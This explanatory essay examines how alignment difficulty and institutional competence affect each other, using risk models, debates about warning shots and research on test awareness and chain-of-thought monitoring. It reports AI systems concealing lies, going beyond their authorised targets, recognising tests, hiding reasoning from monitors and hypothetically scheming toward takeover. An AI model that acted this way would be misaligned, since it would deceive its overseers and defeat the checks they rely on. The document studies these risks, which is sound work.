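# How alignment difficulty and institutional response affect each other

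## Alignment difficulty, institutional competence and the model that holds both fixed

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI mostly fear that this work will fail, and that a capable system will pursue goals nobody intended and gain power until people can no longer correct it. How likely this is depends on how hard alignment turns out to be and on how companies, governments and other bodies handle the problem. Their handling matters because a hurried developer may miss a fault that a careful one would catch in testing.

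Alignment difficulty and institutional competence may be linked, but estimates of AI risk often combine them as if they were independent. A visibly dangerous technology can make people cautious. It can also make them hurry, if they think a rival will get there first, or keep quiet about what they have found. The size of the risk and how to respond to it both depend on whether such a link exists and in which direction it runs.

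### The two quantities

Alignment difficulty is how much work, time and restraint it takes to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Suppose a company catches its model lying and retrains it with a penalty for every lie the staff detect. The model may become honest. But as Joseph Carlsmith (2021) pointed out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, it may instead learn to tell only the lies its trainers cannot detect. The company cannot choose which result is usual. If the model usually becomes honest, alignment is fairly easy. If it usually learns to conceal its lies, alignment is hard, because developers need methods that shape the model's objectives as well as its behaviour.

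Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect more trouble with AI than with aircraft or bridges. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, using physical principles they understand, whereas machine-learning developers search for a system that performs well and often cannot explain how it works. A capable AI system might also have an incentive to appear safer than it is during testing, which no aircraft has. Finally, a collapsed bridge does limited harm, but an AI system that copies itself and gathers resources becomes harder to stop over time, which leaves little room for trial and error.

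Institutional competence is how well developers, governments and other bodies detect, slow, fix and contain AI risks. The pharmaceutical industry is a useful comparison. Drug companies gain from reaching the market first, so a simple model of competition would predict that they skimp on safety. Carlsmith observes that such incentives need not produce a race to the bottom, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have kept safety standards high enough. If that explanation is right, institutions prevented the race without the pharmacology having to get any easier.

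Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) separates the "problem profile", the technical facts set by nature, from the "competence profile", the range of problem profiles on which a civilisation would avoid losing control of AI. It divides competence into safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast danger) and capability restraint (the ability to steer or pause development when safety requires it). In its simplified picture, a developer is safe as long as the most powerful system it has built is within the range it can build safely. The amount of safety research the problem requires is therefore part of its difficulty, while the amount and quality of the research people do is part of their competence.

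### Why people disagree about which one drives the risk

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, according to a January 2024 strategy update that Carlsmith quotes. They propose enhancing human intelligence first and leaving alignment to the smarter humans who result. If they are right, ordinary improvements in company safety practice would make little difference, because alignment requires far more. As Carlsmith understands the plan, it begins with a global pause on AI development, so it would still require a great deal from governments.

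Others locate the danger in the institutions. The essay *Alignment is not all you need* describes how the advantage of moving first pressures developers to rush. They might then fail to implement a known alignment solution properly, and a responsible company that slows down risks losing its position to a less careful one. The outcome could therefore be bad even if the technical problem were modest or already solved.

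Part of this disagreement is about how difficult alignment is likely to be. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) sorts scenarios by the technique that would be enough to align AI systems. At the lowest levels, systems are aligned by default or after training on human feedback, and the remaining worries are misuse, reckless actors and institutional mistakes. At the middle levels, systems learn to deceive their overseers, and developers need AI-assisted oversight and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. At level ten, alignment is impossible in principle. Two people who disagree only about which level is correct will name different main causes of the risk.

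### The fixed model

A small model makes this precise. Let *d* stand for alignment difficulty and *c* for institutional competence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Required competence, written c*(d), is the lowest institutional competence that avoids catastrophe at difficulty *d*. It rises with difficulty and acts as a threshold:

catastrophe follows if c < c*(d).

Here, "fixed" means that competence does not depend on difficulty (economists would call it exogenous). Someone can be quite unsure of the value of *c* and still hold it fixed, as long as learning *d* would not change their estimate.

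To illustrate the simplest version, let c*(d) = d, let difficulty be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let c = 0.4. Institutions then cope with every difficulty up to 0.4 and fail above it. The failures cover 60% of the range, so the probability of catastrophe is 60%. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so the 60% is not a forecast.

The example is also less informative than it looks. Setting c*(d) = d in effect measures competence by the hardest problem it can handle, which is close to Carlsmith's own definition. Treating all values of *d* as equally likely in effect measures difficulty by its rank among the cases someone considers possible. On those scales, "competence of 0.4" means "copes with the easiest 40% of cases", and the 60% is the remainder. The substantive assumption is that competence is still 0.4 when difficulty turns out to be 0.9.

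The same model can reproduce the dispute over whether difficulty or competence drives the risk, even between two people who start with the same estimate. Suppose the first person thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, with half the probability spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1. At a competence of c = 0.4, this person puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and raising competence to 0.7 doesn't change it, so they will say that difficulty decides everything. The second person spreads the probability evenly between 0.3 and 0.5. They also start at 50%, but raising competence from 0.4 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely, so they will say that competence decides everything.

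A sharp threshold is unrealistic, since luck can save a careless developer or ruin a careful one. The smooth version replaces it with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

P(catastrophe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (c*(d) − c))).

The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is. When competence equals the requirement, the probability is 50%, and a very large *k* brings back the sharp threshold. With k = 10, c = 0.4 and the same even spread of difficulty, the average probability is 59.8%, so replacing the sharp threshold with a curve barely changes the average. The curve does show more clearly at which difficulties an improvement in competence helps. The table gives the effect of raising competence from 0.4 to 0.5, again with c*(d) = d and k = 10.

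| Difficulty | Catastrophe at c = 0.4 | Catastrophe at c = 0.5 | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| 0.45 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 98% | 1 |

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one quantity on the outcome depends on the level of the other. Better institutions help most when the problem is near the limit of what they can handle, and help little when it is far below or far above that limit. Whether difficulty or competence matters more therefore depends on the levels of both.

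The interaction appears in probabilities but not in odds, because the improvement divides the odds of catastrophe by the same factor, about 2.7, in every row of the table. MIRI's 2017 dialogue about computer security, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, illustrates this difference with a start-up that builds trading drones under a manager with no feel for security. The odds against a secure product are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might multiply the odds of success by five, making them 200,000 to 1 against, but the probability would still round to 0%. For a project that starts with a 15% chance, the same fivefold gain in odds would raise the probability to about 47%.

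Both versions leave out much. Carlsmith notes that difficulty and competence each have many dimensions, and that a strategy such as heavy investment in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) might work well for one kind of problem and badly for another. Martin says his ten levels are ordered but have no fixed distances between them, and he suspects large jumps between levels five and six and between seven and eight. A number between 0 and 1 can therefore rank cases, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 has no natural meaning.

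### Published schemes that pair difficulty with a response

AI developers and analysts have matched levels of alignment difficulty with suitable responses. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), an early and influential example, divided the range of difficulty into three scenarios.

In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques were largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic expected its safety work to matter less in these scenarios and said it might turn to misuse and the social and political disruption that AI could cause. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe was plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort could prevent it, and the company aimed to find safe training methods and spread them. In pessimistic scenarios, alignment was essentially unsolvable. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe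 and to warn the world's institutions so they could stop the development of dangerous systems. For "near-pessimistic" cases, it considered a halt to AI progress while safety research continued.

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) did something similar for governments in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which compares three strategies. They found cooperative development between states most effective when alignment is easier and there is more time. Strategic advantage, in which one side tries to stay ahead, becomes more viable when alignment is moderately difficult or timelines are short, especially if cooperation looks unlikely, but they judged it inherently the riskiest. A global moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard, but they rated it the least viable. This is a good reason to draw c*(d) as a rising line, since the hardest problems call for the response that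 institutions are least able to deliver.

These schemes are advice about what people should do at a given difficulty, but they do not show that anyone will do it or will know which scenario they are in. Anthropic acknowledged that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so it proposed to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

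### Does competence depend on difficulty?

There is a straightforward argument that alignment difficulty affects how institutions respond. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, Carlsmith writes, we would expect people not to fly, rather than constant plane crashes. People may therefore make little unsafe use of a technology that is hard to make safe, because they adjust their use to how safe it is. He expects something similar with AI, at least if capabilities grow gradually. After serious failures, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws, so the conditions of development are "likely to adjust dynamically" to the problems seen so far.

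He counters his own argument by saying that the dangerous systems may be the useful ones. Nobody will release a household robot that attacks the cat, but a system that performs superbly in every test, and would seek power only in circumstances the tests did not cover, is much harder to turn down. The plane argument depends on visible crashes, and such a system may not fail visibly until late.

The fixed model excludes this exchange. Carlsmith calculates the overall chance of success by multiplying the probability of each possible problem by the chance of coping with it, then adding the results. This calculation allows competence to vary from problem to problem. Competence becomes fixed when someone applies one general opinion of how capable our institutions are to easy and hard problems alike.

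When competence reacts (economists would call it endogenous), *c* changes with the difficulty that people discover. The response function describes this relationship, and its slope could be positive, zero or negative. If the slope is positive, some of the hard cases counted as lost in the 60% example would be saved, and if it is negative, some of those counted as safe would be lost. Finding the slope requires tracing the effect of difficulty through four links.

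1. True difficulty has to show in evidence. People can respond only to revealed difficulty, the part that appears in tests, research and incidents, including warning shots (visible, survivable failures that give evidence of a larger danger). A system that behaves well because it recognises a test keeps its difficulty hidden.
2. Evidence has to change beliefs. What decision-makers think of a system depends, on Carlsmith's account, on the effort they put into gathering evidence, the power of their testing tools, their past experience of alignment failures and the general quality of their reasoning.
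3. Beliefs have to change actions. A developer who suspects that a system is misaligned may still release it for profit or prestige, or to keep up with a competitor. Legal liability, damage to reputation and fear of personal harm pull the other way.
4. Actions have to take effect in time. A company can decide on a recall quickly, while new research and regulation take longer. The time between a warning and a measure that takes effect is the response lag, and the faster capabilities grow, the shorter it has to be.

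## How alignment difficulty becomes visible or stays hidden

The most noticeable evidence that alignment is hard is a failure that people survive. Carlsmith expects such failures if alignment proves to be a problem in practice. Relatively weak AI systems would lie to people, break out of contained environments or gain access to resources without permission, and people would catch and correct them. He calls these events warning shots, and he includes misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in a controlled environment.

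Weak systems are the most likely source of warnings about alignment failures because they are easier to correct and worse at anticipating correction. Carlsmith would rather have the warnings early, when the failures are easier to control and people have more time to study them. But some warnings can only come late, because a system that behaves well in testing while planning to seek power after release has to understand itself, its overseers and the difference between a test and real use. If capabilities then grow quickly, little time may remain between the first such warning and systems that are much harder to stop.

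Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who is more hopeful. Garfinkel argues that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and they presumably won't go on building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith gives three reasons to doubt this.

1. People may recognise a problem without solving it. They may also correct what a system does and leave its objectives alone, as when a penalty for detected lies teaches a model to tell undetectable ones.
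2. More capable systems can better predict which behaviour people will detect. Warning shots may therefore become rarer even if alignment has not improved, and people may conclude that they have fixed the earlier problems or that those problems came from a lack of intelligence.
3. Some developers may carry on regardless, for instance because they think the risk is lower than others do. Carlsmith compares climate change, where scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s and the problem was still growing when he wrote in 2021, though he notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute.

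He adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, or might never happen. A system that understands enough to see the benefits of power may need to understand only a little more to avoid getting caught. If so, it could learn to avoid detection soon after it sees those benefits, even while AI capabilities in general grow slowly.

### Weak and strong warning shots

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rohin Shah debated the likelihood of warning shots online when GPT-3 was still a leading language model. They began with different ideas of what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo had assumed that it would have to kill someone or cost millions of dollars. Hubinger required obvious real-world harm from a deployed model, since studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example. Shah would count anything that could lead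 experts to agree about the danger, including a result from training.

Kokotajlo then distinguished weak warning shots, such as minor deception or unsafe behaviour, from strong ones, in which an AI system tries to take over the world and fails. Shah gave rough probabilities for four degrees of severity.

| Severity | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with damage mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its user would disapprove | 95% |
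| Moderate, comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | A system blows up a building after hiding its plans from everyone | 60% |
| Strong | A system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These numbers are personal guesses, conditional on capabilities growing without a sudden jump and on nobody having solved the problem by the time systems able to cause that level of damage are doing a significant share of the world's work.

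Kokotajlo thought strong warnings might never come. On a ship whose crew is considering mutiny, he argued, the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain gets no failed mutiny to learn from. Similarly, if AI systems can deceive people and judge whether a takeover would succeed before they are able to take over, the first attempt is likely to succeed, even if all three abilities improve gradually. Shah accepted this for takeovers but thought it had little bearing on what would happen, because he expected AI systems to behave like people, who deceive one another for small gains all the time and often get caught.

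Hubinger, who counted only real-world harm as a warning, doubted that even weak warnings of deception would come. He expected advanced AI systems to resemble one another, because developers copy them, fine-tune them from the same base model and use one generation to help build the next. If training failed to catch deception in the first advanced system, the others would probably be deceptive too, and they could all wait to act together until people could not recover.

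Shah replied that developers would fine-tune systems for very different tasks, so a shared algorithm did not guarantee shared goals. Humans are also built very much alike and still fail to coordinate. In his view, similarity would mainly prevent one AI system from exposing another. An incompetent system could still bungle its deception, and a researcher could still demonstrate that a system was misaligned. Hubinger agreed that similarity would barely affect the chance of finding deception in a laboratory. Much of this dispute therefore disappears under Carlsmith's definition, which includes laboratory findings. But Kokotajlo and Shah still disagreed about how people would respond to weak warnings, with Kokotajlo expecting only a moderate increase in caution and Shah expecting a major one.

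### Why the hardest problems may produce few visible failures

Carlsmith's second reason for doubt describes a change over time as systems become more capable, but the same reasoning can apply to a comparison between easy and hard alignment problems. Visible failures would then be most common when alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is easy, systems seldom misbehave, so developers see few failures. If it is moderately hard, systems often pursue the wrong goals and do it clumsily, so developers see many failures. If it is very hard, training may produce systems that pursue the wrong goals but behave well whenever someone is watching, so developers again see few failures.

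Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the amount of misbehaviour equals the difficulty *d*, on the scale from 0 to 1, and people can see a share of it equal to 1 − d. Visible failure is then

V(d) = d × (1 − d).

The rate of observed failures is 0.09 at a difficulty of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 again at 0.9. Someone who starts with no view about the difficulty and observes a rate of 0.09 should consider 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely. If they take the low rate as proof that alignment is easy, they will be wrong half the time.

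The formula is invented, and a different assumption removes the hump. If people always see half of the misbehaviour, visible failure is d/2, which rises steadily, so the number of visible failures is a good guide to difficulty. The hump appears only if the visible share falls proportionally faster than misbehaviour rises.

One reason to expect this is that concealment is part of what makes alignment hard. In Martin's ten levels, for example, deception begins only in the middle of the scale. Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A system may show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while it is still too weak to be dangerous. They expect any clear disaster to come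 from a much less capable system, so companies could blame its stupidity and propose a smarter one as the remedy.

Garfinkel and Shah's position suggests instead that harder alignment problems show up sooner and more often. If alignment is very hard, more systems should turn out misaligned, and this should begin early in development, when they are still bad at hiding it. A misaligned system would also have to hide successfully every time, because investigators need to catch it only once.

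A hard alignment problem may produce more visible failures than an easy one before AI systems can predict what their overseers will notice, and fewer afterwards. Early failures would then be better evidence of how hard alignment is than a later lack of visible failures. If visible failures surge and then decline, either alignment or concealment has improved, and counting failures is not enough to tell which.

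### Training away the symptom

Developers can also make failures disappear without removing their cause. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the fire to its probable causes and changed the design, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model does something nobody wanted, its developers cannot investigate it this way. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they instead retrain the model until the behaviour is rare.

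OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to tell whether an alignment problem has been fixed or only hidden. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, the company built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra also received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

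These results could come from a real improvement in alignment or from training that removed the behaviour only from situations resembling the tests. OpenAI amended the card six days after release to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Looking for evidence on purpose

Accidents are an unreliable source of evidence, so developers and outside researchers also test systems for danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what such tests can reveal. They ranked dangers along a single scale and estimated how dangerous a system is by the highest level that any test detects. A system cannot pass a test for something it is unable to do, so in their model the estimate is never too high, but it may be far too low.

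How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, which they write as *r*. If sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance of discovering that a system at danger level *y* has passed a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−r × (y − y*)).

With a test sensitivity of r = 1, testers have a 63% chance of noticing that a system is one unit past the threshold. At r = 0.5, the chance drops to 39%. Bova and colleagues found that underestimates and delays grow when testing does not keep up with capabilities, and they identified competition between leading AI companies as one cause.

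Their model concerns dangerous capabilities rather than alignment itself, but it helps to separate two ways that tests can miss danger. If testers have no working tests above a certain level of danger, their estimate stops rising once systems exceed that level. The estimate falls, as it does after the peak of the hump, only if systems also start to pass tests that would once have caught them. A lack of good tests therefore explains a plateau in the evidence, but a decline also requires concealment or suppressed symptoms.

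Researchers can study concealment by building it into a model. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ramjee used a model with a deliberate "backdoor", a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave. The model did its intermediate reasoning in numerical states that people cannot read. Its output could look aligned, but a probe of those states still detected the misaligned reasoning. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces such a model, or whether a probe would work as well when nobody knows what to look for.

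Policymakers need a way to combine this evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. The think tank tracks seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It defines five warning levels above a normal baseline.

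| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
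| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Her colleague Mariami Tkeshelashvili says some of the behaviours already appear in production systems, where people often dismiss them as glitches. This description matches the wording of level 2 or higher.

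The scheme gives officials a shared vocabulary and a reason to act before level 5. But it assumes that evidence accumulates as danger grows. Concealment raises the warning level only after someone discovers it, so if a system hid its goals successfully, the level would depend only on the other evidence. If the hump is real, a falling level could be a good or a bad sign.

### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

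If an AI system can tell when it is being observed, it can behave well only at those times. Researchers have begun to measure evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about every record, choosing the questions from a list of 20 to suit that model. A record's score was the share of answers that classified it as an evaluation, so four out of five gave 0.8.

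They then calculated AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, with Anthropic's rising from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. In a 2025 benchmark of nine models on 1,000 records, Needham and colleagues had already found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the records and questions differed.

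Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked directly. A model may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. The wording of the question may also encourage it to suspect a test, although AUROC is unaffected if this raises all scores equally. The records of real use came from public sources that may not resemble a company's traffic. If a model pretended not to recognise a test, the benchmark would understate its ability.

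Evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted comes from what they write while they work. Li and colleagues recount that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluation in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. They are also minimums, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

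A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In several experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Awareness could make a model behave better because it is being observed, or worse because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Some test failures may therefore exaggerate the danger. Awareness by itself does not establish the far side of the hump, though it does remove one obstacle to reaching it.

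### The declining value of written reasoning

If behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, overseers can try to read a model's reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, had it been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for such monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and the text must be readable and reflect the computation that produces the answer. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than one that sees only the model's actions.

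Overseers need more than readable text. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Google DeepMind already reports a similar measure, and describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

In the starkest disclosure, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information when the model misbehaved. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking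 text and stressed that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had asked for evasion. Even so, Astra was flagged less often for misbehaviour while its reasoning became harder to monitor. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls a model that misbehaves less but hides better "exactly the scary combination".

A change in how models compute may contribute to the decline. A looped model runs its internal calculation several times, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two such models, called Ouro, on eight tasks with different numbers of loops. Monitorability fell consistently as the number of loops increased on engineering, logic and science tasks, but not on the others. Neither weaker reasoning nor shorter texts explained the fall. Across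 32 comparisons between four loops and eight, changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. Press reports have suggested that Astra uses a looped design, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about the five conditions and found that none of the three companies reports a full set of measurements, although each measurement has been reported by at least one of them. The companies mostly rely on private evaluations and use different methods. The public knows from the companies that the reasoning of some leading models has become harder to monitor, but it cannot tell at which company this problem has worsened the most.

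## Whether visible failures lead people to act

Evidence of misalignment matters only if people believe it and act on it. They may fail to act even with the evidence in front of them, according to an influential argument that starts from a psychology experiment about smoke.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent a few minutes later and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. How the students responded depended on who else was there.

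| People in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students, none of them in on the experiment | 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students |

If the three students in each group in the middle row of the table had behaved as they would alone, the chance that at least one of them reported the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The actual figure was 38%. In the condition with actors, nine students stayed the full six minutes, coughing and waving the fumes away, according to the psychologists' account quoted in *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008).

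The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person acts calm to avoid looking frightened, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The students who stayed gave a different account. They said they had decided it was not a fire, and guessed it was steam, smog or a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

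The smoke experiment tested few groups, and other research is more hopeful about bystanders. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts, in which someone stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when many people were present. Both findings could be right. Each person in a crowd may be less likely to act than a person alone, while a large crowd still contains someone who will. A street fight is also hard to mistake for something harmless. An AI model's misbehavior in a test is more like the smoke, because people can explain it as role-play or the result of a badly designed test.

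### Why Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm for AI

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain why people were doing so little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He argued that most fire alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave a building more readily for the alarm. If they hesitated over smoke because a fire seemed too unlikely, they should hesitate even longer over an alarm. Yudkowsky concluded that they hesitate over smoke because they are afraid of looking foolish.

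A fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, and knows that the others know this too. People can then walk out without fear of losing face. Smoke doesn't create common knowledge, because someone can see it clearly and still wonder what the others make of it.

Yudkowsky then argued that no development in AI will work like an alarm. Experts often fail to foresee breakthroughs, even their own. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less than those inside it.

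People can also take an impressive AI result as evidence that the task was easier than they had thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess required less general intelligence than they had assumed. Leading researchers named signs that would convince them, such as seeing how to build AGI with their current tools, but Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late to be useful. He therefore expected disagreement to continue until someone had built AGI.

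He added a "law of continued failure": a society careless enough to ignore a foreseeable danger is unlikely to respond competently to the next sign of it, because one that could would mostly have prepared already. He advised starting work on alignment without waiting for a signal.

Yudkowsky's essay is about signs that AGI is near, but its reasoning also applies to signs that alignment is hard. These are at least as open to dispute, and developers have commercial reasons to dispute them. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI arrived, that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Language models can now do so, yet people still disagree about the danger, which fits his view that people would reinterpret each sign as it arrived.

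### Grace's objection

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied to him in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She tentatively accepts that people hide their fear and that groups underreact as a result. She denies the next premise, that fire alarms work mainly by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. She also denies that people need such a signal before they can act on a danger.

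Grace's first evidence is that people often don't respond to alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang too. A participant who was alone still got up to investigate, and those surrounded by actors still stayed. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a safety vest told them to leave. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert Grace quotes says that customers who had paid for their meals could smell the smoke and hear the alarms, but thought they had time to finish eating. If people ignore alarms this often, hearing one can hardly assure them that everyone else agrees it is time to leave.

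Grace thinks that alarms also help in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they give a cautious person something to point to other than their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, an authority will be angry with anyone who stays, and the noise is unpleasant enough to drive people out. Most of these effects come in degrees, and AI already has partial equivalents. For example, a worried person can cite a survey of machine-learning researchers that Grace helped run, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

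In her account, concern usually builds through conversation. One person casually mentions the smell of smoke, another agrees and sounds a little more worried, and someone gets up to look. She finds the same pattern in larger risks. A few biologists worried about recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) before the field met at Asilomar to discuss precautions, and other scientists opposed them until the end. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences prompted several countries to ban CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but smaller groups had presumably been worried and investigating before that.

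She also doubts that embarrassment is the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, participants overheard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. People who thought others could hear it too were less likely to help, even though nobody could see what they did.

Grace's account of how concern spreads fits the years since 2017 better than Yudkowsky's does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites a 2023 statement in which many experts expressed concern about losing control of AI, so it had become respectable to worry in public without any single event that everyone accepted as proof. But the disagreement about what to do is mostly about time, and Grace admits that the gradual process does not look obviously up to the challenge. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol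 to phase them down in 1987. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, but thirteen years could be far too long for a technology whose capabilities change noticeably within months.

### Soares and the test of COVID-19

Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, made a more pessimistic argument based on how governments responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, a disaster nobody could miss, which he treated as a practice run for AI. In early 2021, he had advised people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on catastrophic risks, to do everything they could to make governments act sensibly on biological risk. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which alters what an organism can do and, in the worrying cases, makes dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease.

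Soares thought restricting this research should be much easier than restraining AI. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments often fund the research, so they could stop funding it, and by his account few people have a stake in continuing it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet Soares judged that campaigners against the research had achieved almost nothing. He argued that if governments fail at this easier task, nobody should count on them to restrain AI.

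Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only small or imprecise interventions from governments, an argument he said he did not really understand. The second was that advisers who took biological risk seriously were still too junior and would have more influence after another twenty years. He had more sympathy for this reply, but thought anyone who relied on it had to explain why sensible advice would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

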